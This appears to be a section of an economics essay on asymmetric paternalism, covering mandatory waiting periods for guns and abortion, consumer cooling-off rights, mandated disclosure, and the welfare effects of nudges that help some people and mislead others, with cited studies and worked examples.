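Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, studied a Tennessee law that from 2015 required an extra trip for counselling at least 48 hours before an abortion. Lindo had earlier been an expert witness in litigation over the law. They estimated that it raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by 48–73%. The overall number of abortions seems to have fallen, but the data are too limited to be sure.

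The extra appointment cost a woman $25–70 in fees, and up to about $250 once Lindo and Pineda-Torres included travel, childcare and lost wages. The cost could be much higher if the wait led to further delay, because a later abortion may require a different procedure at a more distant clinic. For some women the total was as high as $929. Surveys of patients in other states also found burdens that are harder to measure in money. In Utah, a third of women had to tell someone about the abortion whom they would not otherwise have told.

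In the convertible example, a buyer harmed by the wait could lose at most $50, because he could come back a week later. A woman who can't arrange a second trip, or who passes the legal time limit while arranging it, has no such second chance, so she loses the whole of μ, which may be very large. An official who looked only at the length of the wait would miss this, because the same 24 hours can barely affect one woman and prevent another from having an abortion.

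Many supporters of mandatory waiting periods for abortion also want to protect the fetus. That isn't a paternalistic aim, any more than preventing homicide is, so a test based only on the woman's own welfare can't determine whether these laws are justified.

### Are waits asymmetric?

Camerer and his co-authors count compulsory waits as asymmetric paternalism when the delay does little harm compared with the mistakes it prevents. Grossmann denies that they qualify, because they delay everyone, including people who have already thought carefully about their decision.

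Grossmann is right by the strict Pareto test, which Dana's one-day wait for her lamp failed. But automatic enrolment in a pension also fails that test, because opting out takes some effort, and hardly any real policy would pass. It seems more useful to treat asymmetry as a matter of degree and ask how large the burden is. A few days' wait for a hunting rifle is a small burden compared with a suicide. Having to make a second trip is a substantial burden if it costs several hundred dollars or puts an abortion out of reach, whatever one thinks of the law.

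The burden of a waiting period also depends on whether buyers would have to wait anyway. Under the Brady Act, the police used the five days to check whether the buyer was allowed to own a gun, so some of the delay was unavoidable. Once instant computer checks replaced the police checks in 1998, many states dropped their waiting periods. A state that keeps one today has to justify the whole delay by the benefits of waiting itself.

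### Do waits take the place of bans?

People who dislike bans might still welcome compulsory waits if officials used them instead. Grossmann tested this with a representative sample of 2,702 American adults, who made rules for somebody else playing a game. The player sees 25 boxes and earns $20 for each one opened, but one randomly chosen box wipes out all the winnings if opened. Opening 12 or 13 boxes gives the highest average earnings, about $125. On average, the rule-makers thought the player should open 9.6 boxes and expected a typical player to open 11.4.

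Every rule-maker could set a cap on the number of boxes their player could open. Some learned that their player would decide on the spot, others that the player would have a day to think, and others that the player could revise the decision a day later. Rule-makers expected that players with a day to think would open about one box fewer, which most of them would have regarded as an improvement. Yet the average cap was between 17 and 18 boxes in every group, well above what the rule-makers themselves considered wise.

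A further 690 rule-makers could choose whether to make the player wait a day, and 38.7% did. Their caps were just as strict as those set by rule-makers who didn't impose the wait. When a wait was an option, 78.0% of rule-makers restricted the player in some way, compared with 67.9% when it wasn't. The wait was an extra restriction, and the player got no additional freedom in return.

Grossmann suggests that rule-makers think the two rules address different people. A wait might correct someone inclined to open a few too many boxes, while a cap stops the reckless player who would open 20. He can't confirm this, because he asked only about the average player.

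The result bears on the argument between Whitman and his critics about whether mild policies lead to harsh ones. Frederick expected mild measures to reduce the demand for bans, while Whitman would have feared that they would increase it. In this experiment they did neither, though a single decision leaves no time for attitudes to shift. Both rules were also unusually easy to impose, because the rule-maker gave up nothing and the wait took no extra time from the player, whose survey lasted two days regardless. Grossmann warns that a calm game of chance may be a poor guide to decisions about guns or abortion, where feelings run higher and rule-makers might expect a wait to change more minds.

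## The right to cancel or reverse a decision afterwards

A right to cancel seems to avoid the main drawback of a compulsory wait. The man who buys a convertible on the first warm Saturday of the year can drive it home that afternoon. If he only wanted it because of the sunshine, he returns it within the week for a refund. If he had been planning to buy it for ten years, he doesn't use the right, and he gets a week of driving, worth $50 to him, that he would have lost by waiting.

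A man who regrets buying a car still has to take it back. Under a compulsory waiting period, a buyer who does nothing ends up without a car, whereas under a right to cancel he ends up keeping it. A mistaken buyer therefore benefits from a right to cancel only if he realises his mistake in time, knows he can cancel and gets round to it. People who made the mistake through inattention or procrastination are the least likely to do so.

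Suppose 100 people buy the car, those who buy it by mistake lose $1,000 each on average, and a waiting period would prevent all of these mistakes. The table shows the total benefit to buyers, leaving out the bother of cancelling and the cost to the dealer.

| Policy | 20 of the 100 are mistaken | 2 of the 100 are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| One-week wait | $16,000 | −$2,900 |
| Right to cancel, if half of mistaken buyers use it | $10,000 | $1,000 |
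| Right to cancel, if one in 20 uses it | $1,000 | $100 |

The right to cancel is safer when mistakes are rare, because it costs deliberate buyers nothing in this example. When 20 buyers are mistaken, the right to cancel works better than the wait only if more than 80% of them cancel.

### How often buyers cancel

Rights to cancel spread through the United States in the 1960s and 1970s to protect householders from door-to-door salesmen, whom they couldn't get away from by leaving, as they could in a shop. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that must let customers cancel, typically within three days. In 2010 his research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, most of them home improvement contractors and the rest gyms and debt management firms. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers written notice of the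 right to cancel.

Of these 155, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported that 10% or more of their buyers cancelled.

Sellers who told buyers about the right in conversation as well as in writing were more likely to report cancellations. Among those who gave only written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned it in conversation. The difference is statistically significant, but sellers chose whether to mention the right, and those who did may have differed in other ways. One seller who avoided the subject explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation" by raising it. Even among the sellers who did raise it, 57% said that fewer than 1% of buyers cancelled, or none.

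About nine in ten of the businesses declined to take part, and Sovern suspects that those using the hardest sales tactics were among them. The sellers who did answer may have been mistaken about how many customers cancelled, or reluctant to admit it. They also couldn't say how many customers wished they had cancelled, and without that number we can't judge whether 1% is too few.

Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) reported a telephone survey of 1,500 people in the Australian state of Victoria. It estimated that 8% of Victorians had used a legal right to cancel a purchase in the previous two years. About 43% had bought something that carried this right, so nearly one in five of those buyers had cancelled at least once.

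This is far more than Sovern's sellers reported, probably in part because the purchases were different. Most of the Victorians who cancelled had signed up for gas or electricity and could cancel before the new supply began. One woman, Mandy, agreed to switch supplier when a salesman came to her door, then cancelled because her existing supplier offered her a better price. Over half of those who cancelled said the deal was no better than their old one or would not benefit them, while 12% mentioned pressure from the salesperson. Many seem to have used the cooling-off period to compare offers rather than to reconsider an impulsive decision.

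### Noticing, knowing and acting

A quarter of the Victorian buyers had second thoughts about a purchase. Of the dissatisfied buyers asked why they hadn't cancelled, 23% said the time had run out, which was the most common answer. Another 16% hadn't thought of it, and 9% said it seemed too hard.

Some mistakes take longer to show up than any practical cancellation period. Louise and her husband paid about A$8,000 for educational software after a salesman told them that their children were falling behind at school. They had ten days to cancel, but the children didn't lose interest until later. In an American survey from 1981 that Sovern describes, about 82% of buyers received their goods after the three-day cancellation period had ended, so they had to decide whether to cancel before seeing what they had bought.

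Others don't know they can cancel. A third of the Victorian buyers were unaware of the right when they bought. One company sold courses on getting rich at seminars where the law gave buyers no right to cancel, but it sometimes put a money-back guarantee in the small print. Its representative told the researchers that the one time it promoted the guarantee, about 70% of buyers asked for a refund. This is one person's recollection of one event, but it suggests that clear notice can matter a lot when most people have bought in the excitement of the moment.

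But knowing about the right may not be enough. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an experiment that he and Josh Newton of Deakin University ran as an online survey of 759 people. Consumer Action Law Centre, the advocacy group that commissioned the work, reports the results in a brief, *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016). Participants made a choice, and some could later change it by getting in touch, but none did. When the researchers contacted people and offered them the same alternative, 30% took it. An online survey can't reproduce the stakes of an A$8,000 contract, but the result suggests that some people keep a choice they like less because they would have to make the first move to change it.

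Sovern and Harrison both point to the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. In one experiment that Sovern cites, 89% of people given a mug refused to swap it for a chocolate bar, and 90% of those given the chocolate refused to swap it for the mug. The effect makes low cancellation rates harder to interpret. If a woman would have turned down a massage chair the day before she bought it, but wants to keep it now that she owns it, her choices conflict, and P* doesn't determine whether she should send it back. This problem doesn't arise for people who still want to cancel but never get round to it.

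### Whether sellers behave better

A right to cancel may help buyers even if few of them use it. Sellers who know that buyers can leave may offer better deals and apply less pressure, so few buyers will want to leave. Sovern mentions this possibility in an interview, Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*. In his article, though, he calls it implausible that something so rare would deter unscrupulous sellers. The right could still deter them, because a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, but only if buyers would cancel when sellers treated them badly. The Deakin experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would.

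There is a little evidence on each side. In the 1981 survey, 77% of telephone buyers were very satisfied in states with a right to cancel such purchases, compared with 70% in states without one. The samples were small, and people in states without the right were slightly more likely to think they had it than people in states with it.

More recent evidence from Australia is less encouraging. Buyers there have ten business days to cancel after an unsolicited sale, such as by telephone or at the door. About 40% of people who had made such a purchase in the past two years had regretted it, according to *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, a July 2026 summary of a review by the ACCC, the country's consumer regulator. Buyers reported that only 63% of salespeople had told them they could cancel. Sales practices might be even worse without the right to cancel, but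 the right hasn't solved the problem.

The right to cancel may even add to the problem, because salespeople can use it to close a sale. In The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016), Harrison said that they do this deliberately and are trained to do it. At a telecommunications company in the Victorian study, 20% of customers cancelled while sales staff were using the right to reassure people who hesitated. After the company told staff to stop, the cancellation rate fell to 5%.

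Suppose such reassurance raises the number of mistaken purchases from 10 to 20 in every 100 sales visits. Half of those 20 buyers must then cancel to bring the number back to 10. If fewer do, more people end up with things they don't want than if the right to cancel had never existed. But reassurance can also help a buyer who has good reason to be unsure. If she can't tell whether a massage chair will ease her husband's back pain until he has tried it, the right to return it makes buying it a reasonable gamble.

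### Making cancellation easier

Under European Union law, the right lasts longer and is easier to use than the American version. People who buy online, by telephone or at their door generally have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery, so buyers can see what they have bought before deciding whether to keep it. If the seller fails to tell them about the right, they get up to 12 more months.

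Directive 2023/2673 added an online withdrawal function, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026. If people can make a contract on a website or app, the trader must let them withdraw from it there too. A clearly visible button or link, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, must stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The buyer identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal, and the trader must then send an acknowledgement with the date and time.

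This should help people who have decided to cancel but dread writing a letter or arguing with a salesperson. It does less for those who have forgotten about the purchase or never look for the button. The Deakin result suggests that a message shortly before the deadline, asking whether they want to keep what they bought, would help them more. A deliberate buyer would need only a few seconds to read it.

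The Australian regulator wants to go further and replace the right to cancel unsolicited purchases with an "opt-in" rule. A sale would take effect only if the buyer confirmed it within a set period, separately from the sales conversation. This is a form of compulsory wait, and buyers who do nothing end up not buying. Harrison, who proposed a similar rule, argues that people will confirm if they want the product badly enough. Yet participants in his experiment who had to get in touch to opt in didn't do so either, so the rule could also block many deliberate purchases. That matters less when a large share of purchases are mistakes, as the Australian figures on regret suggest, and when buyers can easily get the product elsewhere. Consumer groups wanted a complete ban on unsolicited selling, but the regulator preferred to keep it available for the minority who value it.

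### What it costs people who never cancel

Deliberate buyers often have to wait even when the law doesn't require it. Sellers don't want to deliver goods that may come back used or install equipment they may have to remove, so many wait until the right to cancel has expired. Most of the sellers in the Victorian study said they worked this way. The right to cancel then delays deliberate buyers about as much as a compulsory wait would, without the advantage that a mistaken purchase doesn't go ahead if the buyer does nothing.

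Some laws let buyers give up the right to cancel if they are in a hurry. This helps a shift worker who needs a car to get to work, but it also lets sellers avoid the law. Some used-car dealers in Victoria had 30–40% of their customers sign such a waiver, usually without mentioning it until the customer came to collect the car. An introduction agency that charged a A$1,000 joining fee picked out clients who looked likely to change their minds and had them sign a request for it to start work immediately.

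When sellers do deliver at once, they have to cover the cost of returns. Sovern reports that returns came to almost 9% of American retail sales in 2012, most of them presumably under shops' own policies. If 9 of every 100 items come back and each return costs the shop $20, it has to charge about $2 more for each of the other 91 to break even on returns. People who choose carefully and never return anything pay the extra $2 too. Consumer Affairs Victoria expects sellers to pass on such costs, but it has no measurements of how much prices rise.

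The right to cancel probably costs little for services that haven't started. In Sovern's survey, 83% of businesses that answered the question said it had cost them nothing or very little. When the American government asked for comments on its rule for door-to-door sales in 2009, the only merchant to object sold fresh fish, which would be worthless by the time he could collect it from a customer who had cancelled.

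Being able to reverse a choice may also make it less satisfying. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) studied photography students who were choosing which of their prints to keep. Those who could change their minds later liked their prints less than those who couldn't. Students had not expected the option to make any difference. In a further study, most participants wanted to be able to change their minds, even though this interfered with the process by which people usually grow to like what they have chosen.

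If this also applies to shopping, a right to cancel leaves people who never use it worse off. An analyst who looked only at their choices would miss this harm, because most people choose to have the right. But they wrongly predict how it will affect them, which is one of Bernheim and Rangel's grounds for disregarding a choice. Still, the finding is a weak argument for holding people to contracts they signed under pressure, because a family that gets used to having bought unwanted software is still A$8,000 poorer, while a student who grows to like one of two photographs has lost nothing.

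## Mandated disclosure and its supposedly negligible cost

A right to return a car within a week is little use to a buyer who has never heard of it, so the law usually makes the seller give written notice. Governments also require businesses to disclose many other facts, from the interest rate on a loan to the calories in a sandwich. Camerer and his co-authors see such rules as close to the ideal asymmetric policy. People who already know the facts lose almost nothing by ignoring the notice, and people who don't may avoid an expensive mistake.

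In terms of the cost-benefit test, defenders of mandated disclosure claim that C is close to zero and B is large. A notice can't easily meet both conditions. If nobody reads it, it doesn't burden anyone, but it doesn't help anyone either. Ideally, people who don't need the notice would skip it and the rest would read it. But someone who wrongly thinks he knows his credit card's interest rate sees as little reason to read about it as someone who does know.

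### How far a notice gets

A notice prevents a mistake only if the person about to make it sees the notice, reads it, understands it, believes it applies to them and acts on it. If half of the people who reach each of these five stages get through it, only one in 32 gets through them all, so a notice about a $200 mistake saves the average person who would make it $6.25. Suppose the notice costs 50 cents per person to print and post, and takes up 50 cents' worth of each person's time. It then breaks even if 16% of the people who receive it would otherwise make the mistake. If it corrected every mistake, it would break even at 0.5%.

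Almost no one reads contracts. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it. If only two in 1,000 see the licence, disclosing a term there that would cost a buyer $200 would save shoppers an average of 40 cents at most.

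Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that very few software shoppers read the licence, that displaying it more prominently hardly changed this, and that those who did read it were just as likely to buy however one-sided the terms were. These findings also weaken a common argument for leaving contracts alone, that a few careful readers protect everyone because sellers don't want to lose their business.

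An interest rate is much easier to read than a licence. In *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017) worked with a Mexican bank whose riskier customers paid an average of 44% a year in interest on their credit cards. In a survey, 92% of these customers said they read their monthly statements carefully, but only 3% said they knew their exact rate. The average customer could probably have saved about 1,800 pesos a year, or a fifth of a month's income, by moving the debt to the cheapest of Mexico's five largest banks.

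The bank sent 12,900 randomly chosen customers a letter showing their own rate in very large type. Their average debt was about 18,000 pesos. Compared with customers who got no letter, the recipients owed 35 pesos less the next month and 14 pesos more the month after, and they were no more likely to close their accounts.

The bank couldn't see who opened the letters, but other messages in similar envelopes did change behaviour, so some customers must have read theirs. A picture of a thermometer showing a high risk of default reduced late payment by about 8%, and a warning against overconfidence reduced debt by 0.7%, though these effects lasted only a month or two. Many customers therefore seem to have read their interest rate without acting on it. They may not have known what 44% meant in pesos, or may have expected to clear the debt soon. On average, customers thought repaying it would take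 13 months, when it would actually take 27. Yet a letter giving them the correct number of months slightly increased late payment.

### A notice and a fee limit in the same law

The American CARD Act of 2009 makes it possible to compare disclosure with a stronger rule. It restricted credit card fees and also made banks show on each monthly statement how long the debt would last if the customer made only the minimum payments, and how much to pay each month to clear it in 36 months. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks, using small-business cards, which the Act didn't cover, as a comparison group.

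They estimate that the fee rules saved borrowers $11.9 billion a year, and found no sign that banks raised interest rates to compensate. The repayment notice saved at most $57 million, about one two-hundredth as much. The share of customers paying at the 36-month rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those customers would otherwise have paid less or more.

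Much of this money came out of banks' profits, so neither measure gets much credit under the cost-benefit test, as with the reminder to streaming subscribers. The fee rules were less heavy-handed than a ban, because banks could still charge customers for going over the credit limit if they had agreed to such fees in advance. Among borrowers with poor credit scores, over-limit fees accounted for more than half of the fall in fees. Much of the benefit to these borrowers may therefore have come from a new default, and those who wanted to be able to exceed the limit could still sign up.

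### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that results like these are typical. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, and their examples include rules for pawnshops, art dealers and dog breeders. For a disclosure rule to work, legislators have to pick the right facts, businesses have to present them clearly, and customers have to use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think all three rarely happen together. One Illinois lending law explains how to calculate unearned interest in a sentence of about 70 words. Businesses may also aim for technical compliance rather than clarity, as the OECD notes in *Enhancing online disclosure effectiveness*. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, which discusses a later book he wrote with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) concluded that disclosure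 "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Part of their explanation is *information overload*. People who receive more facts than they can absorb may miss the ones that matter, and a small phone screen makes this worse. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that even someone who could master one notice couldn't master all the notices she receives. They imagine a person who tries. According to *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, this person pauses the morning news to read the small print in a commercial. Reading ten notices a day for two minutes each would take more than two hours a week.

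A legislator who applies the cost-benefit test to one notice at a time will miss some of this cost. Two minutes is a small C, but a person who spends them on one notice has less attention left for the next. That lowers B for some other notice, which the legislator isn't evaluating. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of hospitals, which have to tell patients about privacy policies and advance directives (instructions for their care if they can no longer decide for themselves). Only about half of patients follow their prescribed treatment, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider believe that disclosures use up attention that patients need for learning how to take their medicine. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much patients would learn with fewer notices.

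Complying with the rules also costs money. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up its advance-directive programme. A small hospital can't spread such a sum over as many patients as a large one can. New York City applied its calorie-labelling rule only to chains of 15 or more restaurants, which spared the smallest businesses.

Disclosure may also displace stronger protection. American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term, but they often require that the contract was also made unfairly, for example by hiding the term. A company that has printed the term in the required form can reply that it hid nothing, even if no customer read the term. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that legislators who have passed a disclosure rule may feel they have dealt with the problem. Disclosure doesn't always replace stronger rules, though, since the CARD Act required a notice and also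 limited fees.

Sometimes a notice mainly helps the people who least need it. The cable company Comcast told customers in its small print that they had 30 days to opt out of compulsory arbitration and so keep the right to sue. Only unusually careful customers would have opted out, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that everyone pays for the resulting lawsuits through higher prices. If so, the disclosure benefited careful people at the expense of careless ones, which is the opposite of what asymmetric paternalism is meant to do.

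### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

A notice can also lead people to make worse choices than they would have without it. In experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore 2005), volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate estimates. Their advisers had better information about the jar, but some earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who kept it secret, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. With disclosure, the estimators earned less and the advisers earned more. A later experiment with house prices had similar results.

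Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, suggest two reasons why disclosure can make advice more biased. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount the advice. Others feel free to mislead once they have given a warning. In a follow-up study, people judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

Loewenstein and his co-authors also studied people who receive advice. Participants chose between two rolls of a die, one of which had prizes worth more than twice as much on average. In pilot tests, about 92% of people preferred the better roll. Some advisers would win a prize only if the participant picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll without revealing their interest, 52% of participants followed the advice, compared with 81% when they revealed it. Participants trusted the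 advice less after the disclosure, but felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it, because that would have implied that the adviser was corrupt.

Most of those extra 29 people in every 100 would have chosen the better roll without the disclosure. For them, C was the difference between a good prize and a poor one, a much larger loss than the few seconds it took to read a sentence. The prizes were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to decisions about surgery or mortgages. The harm also seems avoidable, since participants were less likely to follow the bad advice if they chose in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict from somebody other than the adviser.

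### Notices that changed what people did

Payday loans provide the best evidence for disclosure. A payday loan is a small loan that falls due on the borrower's next payday, typically for a fee of about $15 per $100. Borrowers who can't repay it often renew the loan and pay the fee again. For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) printed information on the envelopes that 77 branches of an American lender used to hand over the cash. One version showed that a $300 loan costs $270 in fees if the borrower keeps it for three months, compared with $15 on a credit card.

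Over about the next four months, customers who received this envelope were 11% less likely to borrow in any pay period than those who received an ordinary one. The branches already displayed their fees on the wall, so the envelope only added them up and provided a comparison. Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly, whereas Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect disclosure to help educated people most.

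Since 2012, Texas has required lenders to give borrowers a similar notice before every payday loan. Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, found that loan volume fell by 13% and stayed lower for at least six months, and that lenders didn't raise their prices. Austin and Dallas also limited each loan to 20% of the borrower's monthly income and made borrowers repay a quarter of the original loan at each renewal. Once the cities began enforcing these limits, loan volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas.

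The larger fall isn't necessarily better, because some people have good reasons to take out a payday loan. Suppose that a mistaken loan costs the borrower $200, that losing a useful one costs $100, and that the notice stops 13 borrowers in every 100 while the city limits stop 50. Suppose also, generously, that both policies stop mistaken borrowers first. If 20 of the 100 are mistaken, the notice is worth $2,600 and the limits $1,000. If 40 are mistaken, the notice is worth the same, but the limits are worth $7,000. The limits are better once more than about 25 borrowers in 100 are mistaken.

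Wang and Burke point out that a perfectly informed and rational borrower wouldn't have reacted to the Texas notice, since the facts in it were already public. The fall in borrowing therefore suggests that some borrowers had been making a mistake. Not everyone who stopped was necessarily better off, though, because some may have paid overdraft charges instead.

### When sellers respond

Disclosure can help people who never read it if it changes how sellers behave. Los Angeles County makes restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that the grades seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to improve their hygiene. Cleaner kitchens also benefit diners who never look at the grade. According to Loewenstein and his co-authors, earlier research on health and safety warnings found that any benefits came more often from businesses changing their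 behavior than from readers changing theirs.

Calorie labels could work the same way. Since April 2022, food businesses in England with at least 250 employees have had to show calories on their menus. Kalbus and Rinaldi (2025), in *Calorie labelling regulations in England*, ask whether the main effect has been on menus rather than on customers. So far, neither effect looks large. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* found no evidence that people bought fewer calories. It cites a study of workplace canteens in which the average dish on offer had slightly fewer calories after each menu change, but customers bought as many calories as before. It also cites a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review estimated that labels reduce a typical meal by 11 calories, or 1.8%, though most of the studies behind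 that figure took place in American laboratories.

Published research may well exaggerate what labels achieve. *A meta-analysis of the real-world impact of sustainability labeling on consumer choices* combined 49 studies of labels on environmentally friendly products. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and correcting for this bias reduced the average effect from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.13. Outside online shopping, the corrected effect was 0.05, which could be due to chance. These labels are about the environment rather than the buyer's own welfare, but research on other labels may have the same bias.

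### Why some notices work

The hygiene grade and the payday envelope each gave people a simple fact in familiar terms, and they could easily act on it by eating elsewhere or not taking out another loan. The Mexican bank's letter was just as simple, but a customer who wanted to use it had to find a cheaper lender or the money to repay the debt. Calorie labels do very little even though anyone can order a different sandwich, perhaps because most diners already have a rough idea which dishes are fattening, or care more about taste. A notice can correct a mistake only if people make it because they lack the information in the notice.

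Regulators can usually check this before imposing a rule nationwide, as Bertrand and Morse's experiment shows. But Fraas and Lutter (2016), in *How Effective Are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, found that American agencies seldom base disclosure requirements on controlled studies.

In *When Disclosure Works Too Well*, Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler show that the effect of disclosure depends on the type of choice. More than 3,500 participants in their experiments chose between $100 gift cards with different fees and waiting times, and kept the card they picked. When one card was clearly the best, displaying the key terms prominently reduced mistakes and narrowed the gap between richer and poorer participants. When participants had to choose between paying a high fee for immediate access and waiting for a cheaper card, prominent terms made better-off participants more likely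 to wait, but didn't have the same effect on those under financial stress. Some participants chose immediate access even when the fee was 40% of the card's value.

Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler suspect that the display reminded poorer participants of their money worries and narrowed their attention to the present. In support of this, lower-income participants reported more financial stress after seeing the terms, and the most stressed did worse on a later cognitive test. But a participant with a bill due that day could have fully understood the terms and still had good reason to pay the fee.

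## Nudges that help some people and harm others

In the gift-card experiments by Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler, displaying fees prominently prevented mistakes in one kind of choice but may have distracted poorer participants in another. Averages can hide such differences, yet researchers often call a nudge successful if average behaviour changes as intended, for example if people buy less soda once it carries a warning.

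*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a nudge's average effect can mislead. Suppose that some soda drinkers never think about their health and drink too much, while others think about it constantly and drink the right amount. The first group may ignore a health warning for the same reason that they ignore their health. The second may take it too seriously and give up drinks they were right to enjoy. Average consumption falls, as intended, but only the deliberate choosers change their behaviour, and they are worse off.

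### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a box of chocolates costs $20 and everyone overvalues it by $4. Its true value varies from person to person and is spread evenly, with 100 people for each dollar, so demand is a straight line. The 400 people for whom the box is worth between $16 and $20 buy it by mistake. They lose $2 each on average, or $800 in total.

If everyone overvalued the box by $8 instead, 800 people would buy it by mistake and lose $4 each on average, or $3,200 in total. As with the car buyers excited by the sunshine, doubling the error quadruples the loss. With n people per dollar and an error of d,

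loss = ½nd²

The formula also covers people who undervalue the box and miss out on something worth more to them than its price.

When people make different errors, the total loss depends on the average of d². This equals the square of the average error plus the variance, which measures how widely people's errors are spread:

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

A label can reduce the first term while increasing the second. Suppose a warning on the box makes half of all shoppers value it $8 less, while the rest ignore it. Half now undervalue the box by $4 and half still overvalue it by $4, so the average error is zero and the shop sells the same number of boxes as it would if nobody made mistakes. But 200 people still buy a box they shouldn't, and 200 turn down a box they should have bought. Each group loses $400, so the total loss is still $800.

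The table compares this warning with two others that have the same average effect.

| Warning | Average error | Variance | Average squared error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | 0 | 16 | $800 |
| Everyone values the box $4 less | $0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Half value it $8 less | $0 | 16 | 16 | $800 |
| A quarter value it $16 less | $0 | 48 | 48 | $2,400 |

Someone who looked only at sales would give all three warnings a perfect score.

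A nudge can also do a lot of good without changing how much people buy on average. In another of Allcott and colleagues' examples, two-thirds of people overvalue a product and one-third undervalue it by the same amount. Better information halves the first group's error and eliminates the second's. Total sales stay the same, but if the errors start at $4, the average squared error falls from 16 to about 2.7.

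### Targeting and noise

Write γ for the amount by which a person overvalues a product, and τ for the change that a nudge makes to her valuation. With bars for averages, the nudge changes the average squared error by

(γ̄ + τ̄)² − γ̄² + 2Cov(γ, τ) + Var(τ)

and welfare rises if the total is negative. The first two terms depend only on average behaviour. The covariance is negative if the nudge lowers valuations most among people who overvalue the product most, which is what an asymmetrically paternalistic policy should do. The last term is never negative, so differences in how people react do harm unless they match differences in people's mistakes. A vague warning can create such differences because people read it in different ways. If the product also harms others, for example through pollution, the cost of that harm per purchase is added to γ.

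### Taxes and prices

A tax of $4 a box would solve the chocolate problem, because everyone makes the same $4 error. Suppose the government adds a label that fully corrects half of all shoppers and doesn't affect the rest. No single tax now suits both groups. The best compromise is $2, which leaves half the shoppers $2 too eager to buy and the other half $2 too reluctant, for a total loss of $200. Without a tax, the same label would have cut the loss from $800 to $400. So a label that corrects some people and misleads nobody can help on its own but do harm when combined with a well-chosen tax. Allcott and colleagues prove that once the tax is at its best level, a nudge's average effect on purchases no longer matters and only the variance does (leaving aside how the nudge makes people feel).

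Price changes also make the average less important. If a $1 tax raises the price buyers pay by 80 cents, the *pass-through* is 0.8. When pass-through is below 1, a nudge that makes a product less popular also makes it cheaper, which brings in other buyers. In the extreme case where supply is fixed, the price falls until every box is sold, so the nudge can only change who gets one.

Deliberate choosers face these price changes too. With a pass-through of 0.8, a nudge that raises people's valuations by an average of $10 raises the price by about $2, including for those who would have bought the product anyway. Allcott and colleagues therefore doubt that asymmetric paternalism, as Camerer and his co-authors defined it, makes sense in markets where prices respond. This is a fair objection to the pure version, in which deliberate choosers lose nothing. The cost-benefit test can accommodate it,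 because the $2 increases buyers' costs and sellers' profits equally.

### Fuel-economy labels

To apply the formula, researchers have to know how mistaken each person is. Allcott and colleagues worked this out in their first experiment from people's own answers. They asked a broad sample of American car owners how far they drove and what they would pay each year to lease various cars if fuel were free. Suppose someone would pay $200 a year more for an inefficient car than for an efficient one if fuel were free, but its fuel would cost her $300 a year more. Her answers imply that the inefficient car is worth $100 a year less to her. If she then says she would pay the same for either car when she has to buy the fuel, she overvalues the inefficient one by $100 a year. Participants earned between $1 and $10, depending on how well their choices matched the values implied by their earlier answers.

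On average, the 1,267 participants overvalued a car that gets 23 miles per gallon, relative to one that gets 30, by $135 a year, as if they ignored 44% of the extra fuel cost. The researchers added $50 a year for climate damage. Participants then chose again, and some of them were shown one of four labels: the official miles-per-gallon rating, the average annual fuel cost, a fuel cost based on the participant's own driving, or an environmental certificate.

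The labels reduced the relative value of the less fuel-efficient car by $59 a year on average, so they would count as a success in an ordinary evaluation. But their effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of $174, and were not noticeably larger for people with larger biases. If the labels had affected everyone by the same $59, they would have produced a gain of $4.36 per car per year. The variation in people's reactions cost $4.43, which turned the gain into a loss of 7 cents. If the best possible tax had also been in place, the labels would have caused a loss of the full $4.43.

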